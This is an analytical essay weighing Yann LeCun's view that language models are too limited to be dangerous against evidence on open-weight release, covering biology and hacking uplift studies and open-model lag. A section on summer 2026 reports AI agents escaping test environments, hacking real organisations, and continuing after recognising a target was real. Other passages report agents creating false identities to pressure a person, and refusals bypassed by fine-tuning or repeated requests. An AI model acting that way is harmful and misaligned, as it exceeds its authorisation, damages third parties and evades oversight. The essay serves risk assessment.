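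In the same interview, LeCun said only that language models "in their purest form" cannot invent new things. Developers were already combining models with other programs. LeCun described systems in which a language model writes many answers and a separate program picks out a good one. He compared this to writing software by producing instructions more or less at random and checking every result, and he thought it a poor way to reason. But people who have downloaded a model can make such additions themselves, connecting it to a search tool, a store of notes and a program that tests its answers. The safety of a release therefore depends on the best system that anyone can build around the weights in the following years, which may be much more capable than the model Meta tested.

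The best reply is that additions can improve a weak model only so far, and that a company can examine each new model before deciding whether to release it. According to 박, LeCun said in Seoul that AI improves gradually in many separate fields, so no system with superhuman powers will appear overnight. If so, Meta would have time to notice that its models were becoming dangerous and stop releasing them. This policy of examining each model first is sensible, and close to what Zuckerberg told Patel. But it relies on testing for its safety, so it would make just as much sense to someone who thought LeCun was wrong about language models.

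### Less intelligent than a person

A machine less intelligent than a person may still be dangerous, though LeCun's comparison of language models with cats encourages people to think otherwise. Harm may require only one ability, and a machine can be very good at one thing and hopeless at others. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* quotes him explaining this unevenness himself. He cited Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that computers can easily play chess and solve integrals but struggle with things people take for granted, such as picking up an object. So a language model can be much worse than a cat at getting around a kitchen but much better than most people at writing code. Quantity also matters, because a program that writes a million mediocre begging letters a day may cheat more people than a brilliant swindler who writes ten.

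In LeCun's defence, most catastrophes would require a long series of different tasks, and failure at one of them can ruin the whole plan. He told TIME that language models lack common sense and so "can make really stupid mistakes". That is a good reason to doubt that such a model could carry out a complicated attack by itself. The weakness is less reassuring when a person is in charge, because the person can check the model's work and do the tasks it is bad at.

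### No proof of danger

LeCun told the Senate that open models had been around for three years without the predicted harm, and he told TIME that RAND had found that language models gave no advantage to people seeking biological weapons. Whether such findings show that a model is safe depends on how likely a real danger was to show up.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that a model gives serious help with a weapon, and that a study would detect such help half the time and never raise a false alarm. If the study finds nothing, the chance of serious help falls to (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9), or about 5%. If the study would detect serious help 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1%. Finding no danger is always some evidence of safety, but it may be weak evidence.

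LeCun could fairly reply that nobody can prove a new technology safe in advance, and that anyone who insisted on proof would never release anything. He conceded to TIME that there are millions of ways to build dangerous AI, but said that the real question is "whether there is a way that it will go right". That is a reasonable answer to people who demand certainty, but a company can do a great deal of testing without reaching certainty. How much it should do depends on how bad the harm could be and whether it can reverse the release, which it cannot once the weights are public.

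### Is the limitation thesis sufficient or necessary?

The limitation thesis is neither sufficient nor necessary for safe release. It could be true even if release was unsafe, and release could be safe even if the thesis was false. The table gives an imaginary model for each combination.

| | Release is acceptably safe | Release is not acceptably safe |
|---|---|---|
| **The thesis is true** | A model that writes passable poems and little else | A model that cannot plan but writes working malware on request |
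| **The thesis is false** | A model that plans well, when equally good ones are already public and defenders use them | A model that plans attacks better than any public model, before anyone has prepared a defence |

Release can be unsafe even if LeCun is right about language models, as the example of the malware writer shows. It can also be safe if he is wrong. Releasing the good planner adds little to what people can already do, because its rivals are already public.

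When a language model does something that LeCun said was impossible, that does not show that Meta should never have released Llama. "If models are weak, release is safe" does not imply "if models are strong, release is unsafe", just as "if it rains, the street gets wet" does not imply that the street stays dry in good weather. A model might become superb at algebra without becoming any more useful to a terrorist. To show that a release is unsafe, a critic would have to show that the particular model helps people do grave harm, that they couldn't get the same help elsewhere, and that defenders wouldn't be able to keep up. LeCun would especially dispute the last point, since he wants strong models to be open as well and expects the good ones to beat the bad ones.

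The thesis that no language model could ever plan would still be useful if it were true, because Meta could then dismiss the worst fears about loss of control for every future Llama without testing for them. If the thesis is false, Meta has to test each model.

### The limitation thesis in late 2026

On the Big Technology Podcast in March 2025, LeCun made claims specific enough to test. He said that language models could retrieve existing solutions but couldn't invent solutions to new problems, and that nobody knew how to build agents except by having them repeat plans they had already learned.

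The clearest evidence against him has since come from mathematics. Early in August 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved ten major problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A few days later, in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) wrote that he considered one of them among the most important unsolved problems in group theory, and that he hadn't necessarily expected to see another of the ten solved in his lifetime.

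On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected with the distribution of prime numbers. The night before, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had been at a dinner where someone asked whether AI would need several more years to do this. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) used "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name coined for language models in 2021, to make fun of the people who still used it seriously.

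Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. People cannot yet follow the proof, which Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes as 60,000 pages long and practically incomprehensible. That doesn't help LeCun's argument, because nobody could have found this proof with Google.

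On November 23 Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs, also checked in Lean, of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s. It implies that the work needed to calculate the permanent of a matrix, an algebraic quantity, grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size. In *VP ≠ VNP*, Lance Fortnow (2026) called it the most important result of the year so far in computational complexity.

Agents have improved too. They often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is hard to do without some kind of planning. They have also improved on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles without instructions, where the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of the puzzles and the leading models scored below 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%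 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one. LeCun had said that AI lacked the ability to deal with a new situation without training for it. ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, although developers had eight months to prepare for puzzles of this type.

LeCun's exception for coding and mathematics allows for some of this. In the keynote that Belshaw transcribes, he said that language models can invent new things "a little bit" in those two fields, partly because a computer can automatically check whether a new program or theorem is correct. The explanation is plausible, but "a little bit" understates a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. In 2025, LeCun had also thought automatic checking was a very inefficient method.

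Other people have defended parts of his view. Gowers doubted that the models were better than humans at every aspect of mathematics, because they work so fast that they would then have produced many more results. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of language models, responded to a larger set of results that OpenAI published in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the results might be a step towards general intelligence, or might only come from exploiting a field where answers can be checked. The ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that the progress is not confined to proofs, though those puzzles are also done on a screen and have a definite right answer. In November, in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) pointed out that Alpöge had guided the work over months, and thought AI could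 not have done it alone.

If Marcus is right, language models still depend on people to direct them, which supports LeCun's view that they are not about to replace human scientists. But this dependence does not support the claim about misuse. Alpöge, an exceptional mathematician, did something with the model that nobody had managed in more than 160 years, and a skilled criminal can also direct a model.

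All these results come from models whose weights are not public, so they don't show what someone could do with Llama. But LeCun's claim is about language models in general, and the best ones are the fairest test of it.

LeCun still denies that language models understand the physical world. In Seoul, according to IT之家's *AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he returned to his example of the teenage driver and said that no company has built a car that can drive itself everywhere or a robot that can do a task without training. He said that language, unlike the real world, had turned out to be easy for machines. In late October he and Randall Balestriero published a study supporting other designs. According to Cadot's *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (2026), the study found that a small model with the right data forms a better picture of the world than a language model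 660 times its size. That may be a good reason to build the small model, but a system with a poor picture of the world can still write working code.

LeCun has also revised his 2024 calculation that a four-year-old has taken in 50 times as much data as a language model. *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun* noted at the time that another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity was about a tenth of his. In the version that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026) reported on November 30, he uses 2 megabytes a second instead of 20 and assumes more text than before, so the totals for the child and the language model are now about the same, at roughly 10¹⁴ bytes each.

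LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never lead to human-level AI. Since the two amounts of data are equal, his argument has to rest on the kind of data, and he says that text captures only a narrow and abstract part of what people know. He may be right, but developers now also train their leading models on images and through trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

The part of the thesis that LeCun still holds is somewhat reassuring about biological weapons, because a model that cannot cope with the physical world cannot do the laboratory work. It is much less reassuring about cyberattacks. These consist of code, which is one of his two exceptions, and an attacker can test whether a program breaks into a computer by running it.

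## Whether limited models can still help people do serious harm

Researchers have tested LeCun's claim that a language model helps people little more than Google does. They can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they use written plans, practice networks and harmless stand-ins.

The results differ by field. In biology, the largest experiment found no clear benefit from using mid-2025 models, though it could easily have missed a moderate one. In hacking, Meta found no significant benefit from Llama 3 in 2024, but two years later models from several companies broke into real organisations without anyone directing them there.

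### Plans for a biological attack

Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, tested Llama 2 in the year it came out. They asked 17 people from the Boston area, ranging from beginners to graduate students in biology, to play a terrorist who wants a historical pandemic virus and says so openly. The participants questioned two versions of Llama 2 70B, Meta's chat model and one nicknamed "Spicy", which outside developers had fine-tuned for about $200 so that it would stop refusing requests.

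Meta's version almost always refused openly malicious requests, while Spicy nearly always tried to answer them. None of the participants gathered everything they needed within their one to three hours, but one came very close. The researchers, who already knew what to look for, got Spicy to take them through the easiest route in about half an hour. They could ignore its false answers, while the participants lost a lot of time to made-up facts and references.

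The experiment shows clearly that fine-tuning had removed Llama 2's refusals, but it is weak evidence that the model gave people more help than they could already get elsewhere. No group used only the internet, and the researchers took their list of necessary facts from public sources, so people with a search engine might have done just as well. Gopal and colleagues were mainly worried about later models, which they expected to provide more information with fewer fabrications.

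The RAND report that LeCun cited did include an internet-only comparison. In the report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had teams plan a biological attack on paper, and found no statistically significant difference between plans made with a language model and plans made with the internet alone.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes a similar test that Meta ran on Llama 3. Pairs of people with little or moderate training had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Some pairs had only the internet, and others also had Llama 3, connected to web search and a library of scientific papers. Experts scored the plans, and Meta found no significant uplift from Llama 3. Meta wrote that it had checked in advance that its sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of pairs or a margin of error, so outsiders cannot tell how large an effect the test might have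 missed.

These studies are reassuring about the models of 2023 and 2024, but they evaluated only plans. A beginner with a good plan may be unable to carry it out, and a model that does little to improve the plan might still help a lot in the laboratory.

### A trial in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested 153 people with hardly any laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use.

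The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet with all AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' filters against dangerous biology questions were off. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

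| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (P = 0.059) |
| Growing cells, people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 (P = 0.025) |

Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the result is very uncertain. The interval in the first row runs from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to models raising it more than two and a half times. The P in the other rows is the probability of a gap at least that large in the models' favour if models made no difference. Researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. For growing cells, P is just above 0.05 for the whole group and below it for people who stayed to the end.

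The trial is decent evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because the real rates were much lower, they calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Someone who had thought there was a 10% chance that models double the odds should, after this result, lower it only to (0.1 × 0.64) / (0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9), or about 7%. For a tripling, the chance falls from 10% to about 3%.

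The partial results suggest that the models helped a little. The researchers divided the work into 22 steps, and for each step except the last one in assembling DNA, a larger share of the group with models reached it. That group also succeeded in growing cells about six days earlier on average. When the researchers pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

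The records of what participants typed help explain why the benefit was so small. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but when people had to assemble DNA, the models often supplied wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors a beginner couldn't recognize. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single model. This fits LeCun's view that much human knowledge is not in text, since a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to hold the equipment.

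### What the trial can and cannot show about later models

Some obstacles in the trial came from the models, and newer models may not have them. Hong and colleagues mention that specialised biology systems released since the trial make far fewer errors with DNA sequences. Models have also become better at interpreting photographs of practical work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which models answer questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in the ten months to September 2026. Furniture is much simpler than a cell culture, but a beginner who photographs a failed experiment needs the same kind of help. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph.

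Users may improve too. The participants had four hours of training in using language models, and those who used them most did no better than the rest. Someone with a biology degree could recognise a wrong sequence and ask a better question, so the trial doesn't measure how much a model helps a trained person. For reasons like these, Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

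Other obstacles would remain even with a perfect model. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which a terrorist would have to get without attracting attention. They also let participants do the tasks separately and simplified some of them. Most participants failed even though the trial was easier than a real attempt in these respects.

The trial is also a reason to be careful with predictions of danger. Before the results came out, biologists and experienced forecasters predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. They overestimated both how well beginners would do and how much the models would help. The same models had beaten experts on written biology tests, so a high score on such a test doesn't show that a model is equally useful in the laboratory.

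A null result for the models of 2025 supports LeCun's claim about the systems of that time, but it can't justify releasing later ones without new tests. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. If biology is one of them, performance has doubled twice between the models in the trial and those of late 2026.

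### Volunteers hacking with Llama 3

Before releasing the weights, Meta also tested how much Llama 3 405B helped people with hacking. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes how 62 Meta employees, half professional hackers and half technical staff from other fields, attacked practice systems. Each person spent an hour on one challenge with a search engine, then an hour on a different challenge with both a search engine and Llama. The researchers recorded how many phases of the attack people completed and how long each phase took.

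According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, neither the experts nor the novices did significantly better with Llama. In a separate test, the model worked on hacking puzzles by itself and did not outperform ordinary hacking tools.

Everyone worked without the model first, so the test can't separate Llama's effect from those of practice, which may have improved people's results in the second hour, and tiredness, which may have worsened them. An hour is also a short time to learn to work with an unfamiliar assistant. Still, if Llama made hacking dramatically easier, even this test would probably have shown it. LeCun's claim about uplift seems to have been roughly right for hacking with Llama as it was in 2024.

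### Attacks on simulated networks

By 2026, testers were asking how far a model could get on its own. AISI builds simulated company networks with security holes and gives a model initial access and a goal. One of these networks, The Last Ones, requires 32 steps in sequence across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, reports results for two Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two, kept pace with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025. A full-length run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with either Claude model. The other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did less well but cost $1.19 a run. It occasionally refused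 a hacking task in AISI's other tests, but the testers got past these refusals by repeating the request a few times.

An open model could therefore do a good part of a network attack by mid-2026, but not all of it. A real, well-defended network would be harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no defenders watching for intruders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But the models worked alone, and a criminal could help when a model got stuck, as a human planner would in Jensen's example from the Senate hearing.

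Closed models improved quickly in the meantime. In December 2026 AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over its hardest simulated network in every completed run, without human help. Their safeguards were off, the network again had no active defenders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. The typical cost with GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

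Open models can also produce finished attack tools. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks. Firefox's developers publish a fix before the updated browser reaches users, and a careful reader can use the fix to locate the flaw. GLM-5.3 wrote attacks on six Firefox releases this way, at roughly $1,000 each, that needed only one click from the victim. The starting information was public, as LeCun said it would be, but working out how to exploit a flaw is much harder than finding its fix with Google.

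### The break-ins of summer 2026

Between July 21 and August 5, 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of how well the models could hack. The companies had reduced or switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability.

OpenAI's models, running as agents in a closed-off test environment, escaped through a previously unknown security flaw and attacked Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for a tool that detects intruders. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging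 Face* (2026) adds that the agents used a secret message board to coordinate the attack, and that OpenAI learned of the break-in only a week after it happened.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. In the tests, the models had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that provided the test environment.

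In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose website had the same name as the fictional target. It took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued after it had recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. The third model, an unreleased research version, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it worked out that the target had nothing to do with the test.

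Meta's case is the most relevant to Llama's history, though the public knows less about it. Meta disclosed it on August 5, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Meta was also working with Irregular, and attributed the accident to a "misconfiguration" that gave the model, Muse Spark 1.1, access to the internet. Meta said the model then exploited a security hole in another company's service, Ortutay (2026) reports in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*. A source quoted by Mann in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model also changed that company's internal systems.

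About four weeks before the disclosure, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) had rated the model's capabilities for loss of control as "moderate or lower" and approved its release. A letter published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked how Meta had contained the model and who had authorised it to reduce the safeguards during testing. Three years earlier, Clegg had defended Llama 2 by saying that Meta's models had no autonomous intelligence.

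These incidents fall between misuse and loss of control. People had told the models to hack something, but nobody had told them to hack these organisations. LeCun's explanation that the test environments were leaky fits the Anthropic and Meta cases well, since the models found an open connection. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because the models had to find an unknown flaw to get out.

The explanation makes little difference to misuse, because a criminal has no reason to build a closed-off environment and would give the model internet access on purpose. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access for its own tests, and on August 4 it disclosed that some of them had taken harmful actions against real people and organisations. Ortutay reports that one agent created false identities online to press a person into approving malicious code. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and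 security efforts* (2026) confirms that Claude Mythos 5 was one of the models involved.

The Claude cases also show that a model doesn't need a good grasp of its situation to do damage. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the program would be wrong if this were the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. LeCun expects language models to make stupid mistakes like this one, and this one led to the harm. The attacks didn't need much brilliance either. Anthropic's models exploited weak passwords and used other well-known methods, and neither of the two victims the company managed to reach had noticed anything.

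Anthropic says the safeguards on its public service would have blocked what the models did. This defence is reasonable, but it applies only to a closed service.

Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, concluded instead from the attack on his company that every defender should have broad access to AI. Fortune's *OpenAI says AI models escaped control, hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff first tried to defend themselves with an American company's model, whose restrictions on hacking got in their way, and then switched to an open model from Z.ai.

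### Recorded misuse of Llama and other open models

The models in the break-ins ran on their developers' and testers' computers. The known cases of people misusing downloaded models are less dramatic, and most involve writing.

WormGPT, one of the earliest chatbots sold to criminals, was reportedly built on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 that was much less capable than Llama 2. In July 2023 the security company SlashNext reported that it had asked WormGPT for an email pressing an employee to pay a false invoice and found the result disturbingly persuasive.

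The best-known case involving Llama concerns the Chinese military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Llama 2 13B to build ChatBIT, a tool intended for gathering intelligence and helping with operational decisions. They fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount compared with Llama's original training data. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised and that its policy prohibited military applications, but it had no way to enforce the policy.

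The case shows that a foreign military institution could adapt Llama without permission, but not that China gained much from doing so. The researchers did not report that the tool was in service, Chinese companies were already making strong models of their own, and Llama 2 13B was far from the best model available by then.

Propaganda is a clearer example of practical use. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a Russian influence network that runs fake news sites, was writing its articles with modified versions of Llama 3 on its own computers. This meant it no longer relied on Western AI companies, which can close propagandists' accounts when they find them. It doesn't show that many readers believed the articles.

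In another case, OpenAI reported in February 2025 that people in China had built a tool to monitor posts about protests on Western social media, and that the tool seemed to run on Llama. OpenAI found out because someone had used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code, and it would not have seen this if that person had used Llama for the corrections as well.

The public record is therefore bound to be incomplete. LeCun told the Senate in 2023 that the harm had not materialised. He was right about catastrophes, and none of the cases above is one. If he meant harm in general, his claim was weaker, because WormGPT was already on sale.

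### How far open models trail closed ones

The closed models that broke into companies in 2026 matter for open release because open models tend to reach the same level within months. Researchers measure this lag by counting the months between the release of the best open model and that of the earliest closed model with about the same score. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on AISI's shorter hacking tasks, so the lag on those tasks was four months.

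| Who measured it, and when | What the tests covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, several tests combined | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, many tests combined | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Photographs of furniture assembly | About 7 months |

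Epoch AI's later figure suggests that the gap may not have narrowed much, though AISI's finding of a 6 to 10 month lag on hacking through most of 2025 had suggested that it was narrowing. The two organisations use different tests. The lag may also be longer than public tests indicate. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analysed 17 tests, put it at 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, which makes its scores on public tests overstate its ability on new problems.

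A model that lags a few months behind the leaders is substantially less capable, because the leaders improve so quickly. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's estimate that the length of hacking task the best models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Length here is the time a human expert would take. At that rate, a model four months behind the leader can manage tasks about 55% as long (1/2^(4/4.7)), and one seven months behind can manage tasks about 36% as long. But open models won't stay weak for long if the lag stays constant, because at the same rate the length of task they can manage grows almost sixfold in a year.

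In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues tested closed models from the summer of 2025. Open models reached that level around the end of 2025 if the lag is four months, or by the middle of 2026 if it is ten. The trial is fairly good evidence about what beginners could do with the open models of that period. The best open models of December 2026 are probably closer to the closed models of spring or summer 2026, which are most of a year newer than those in the trial. AISI warns, though, that its own figures are for hacking and may not hold for other abilities.

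If downloadable models remain four to seven months behind the leading models at hacking, one as capable at it as GPT-6.2 Astra was in November 2026 will be available between about March and June 2027. Many users would need to rent powerful computers to run it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card matched the leading models within about a year. At that pace, personal computers would be able to run a model with the same ability by late 2027.

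These dates assume that open developers keep up the pace and continue to publish their best weights, and neither is certain. AISI cautions that open models may not quickly match the unusually large jump in hacking ability it saw in two closed models in April 2026. The open developers closest to matching that jump are Chinese companies such as Z.ai and DeepSeek, so Meta could delay the date by withholding its weights only if its model were better than theirs.

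## What changes because released weights cannot be recalled

If a developer turns out to be wrong about what its model can do, its options depend on how it released the model. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the old version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August. People were downloading it more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss had had the same fault, OpenAI could have published a better version but could not have made anyone switch.

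### Why a mistake costs more with open weights

The developer may not even find out about its mistake. A company that runs a closed model can notice that many accounts are asking for the same kind of malicious program. When people run a released model on their own computers, its developer depends on news reports and security researchers to learn of misuse, as with the surveillance tool that seemed to run on Llama.

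The developer also can't rely on the safeguards it trained into the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that tampering could remove the safeguards from all 21 open models tested, including Llama models and specially protected versions, with little loss of ability. Casper and colleagues write that such tampering may cost only tens of dollars. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) says that fine-tuning on harmless, commonly used data can make a model more willing to answer dangerous requests.

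A model's abilities can grow after its weights are released. Casper and colleagues note that a little fine-tuning, or several rounds of reasoning, has raised models well above their advertised performance. Tse and colleagues, who work for the AI safety organisation Concordia AI and for Z.ai, recommend judging an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They would also treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of measured ability than a closed one.

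Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release makes worse, because they see no substantial evidence that it does. The evidence is thin, but when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in July 2026, OpenAI could stop running them. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot stop strangers from running copies.

A company can publish a closed model's weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are published. Waiting would lose some months of benefits if LeCun is right that language models are not dangerous, while releasing at once may do irreversible harm if he is wrong. How much each mistake matters depends on the size of the lost benefits or the harm, and on how likely he is to be wrong.

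### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing a model's weights brings benefits *B* worth 10 units. There is a chance *p* of 0.5% that the model is dangerous, in which case the release also does harm *L* worth 1,000 units. On average, releasing at once is worth

*B* − *pL* = 10 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 5.

So the developer should release the model if the only alternative is to withhold it for good. The two options have equal expected value when *pL* = *B*, or *p* = *B*/*L* = 1%. Two developers who are 99.5% and 98% sure that the model is harmless would probably both describe themselves as confident, but only the first should release it.

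Now suppose the developer can test the model first. Testing uses up a fifth of the benefit, because users have to wait, and it catches a dangerous model 80% of the time without ever raising a false alarm. The developer then withholds the model with probability 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.004, and releases a dangerous one with probability 0.005 × 0.2 = 0.001. Testing first is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − 0.004) − 0.005 × 0.2 × 1,000 ≈ 7.0.

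Testing costs about 2 units of benefit and prevents 4 units of expected harm, so it beats releasing at once. The result changes with the chance of danger:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.0 | 7.8 |
| 0.5% | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| 1% | 0 | 5.9 |
| 3% | −20.0 | 1.8 |
| 5% | −40.0 | −2.3 |

Never releasing the model has a value of zero, so if the chance of danger is 5%, the developer should keep the model closed even if it passes this particular test. If the chance is 0.1%, testing is not worthwhile. The limitation thesis would help here, since someone who is nearly certain that language models can't be dangerous can skip the test. But they must be very certain, because with these numbers testing becomes worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds about 0.25%, or one in 400.

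Releasing at once is sometimes better than testing first. If *p* is 0.5% but the test catches only 30% of dangerous models, testing first is worth about 4.5, less than releasing at once. The test has to catch at least 40% to justify the wait. Even with the good test, the developer should release at once if waiting uses up half of the benefit, because testing first is then worth only about 4.0. Waiting could lose that much if defenders urgently needed the model to repair their software.

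A developer needs much less certainty to release a closed model, because it can withdraw the model later. If the company notices the danger and does so after a twentieth of the harm, or 50 units, the break-even chance is 10/50, or 20%, instead of 1%, ignoring the benefits lost by withdrawing it. A belief in the model's limits may therefore be strong enough to justify a closed service but far too weak to justify publishing the weights.

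Nobody knows the values of *p* and *L*. *L* should include only harm that the release adds, so it may be close to zero if an equally dangerous model is already public. But Llama was a series of releases, and Tse and colleagues warn that small risks can add up. If each of ten releases has an independent 0.5% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

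### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with expert knowledge and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's own training methods. They gave one version a web browser and trained it on biology problems, and trained another on hacking puzzles, and the model's refusals almost disappeared.

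They then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On a set of outside biology tests, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It never beat o3 at hacking, and neither model could take over any of five simulated networks without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered versions did not reach the High level.

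Wallace and colleagues gave only gpt-oss the extra training, so the comparison with other open models was uneven. Those models might have improved as well, in which case gpt-oss added less risk than the study suggests. But the study may also have underestimated what gpt-oss can do. The training material was fairly small and included no real, previously unknown security flaws. In the hacking tests, the model often failed for ordinary reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on a promising approach. Better software around the same weights might prevent some of these failures.

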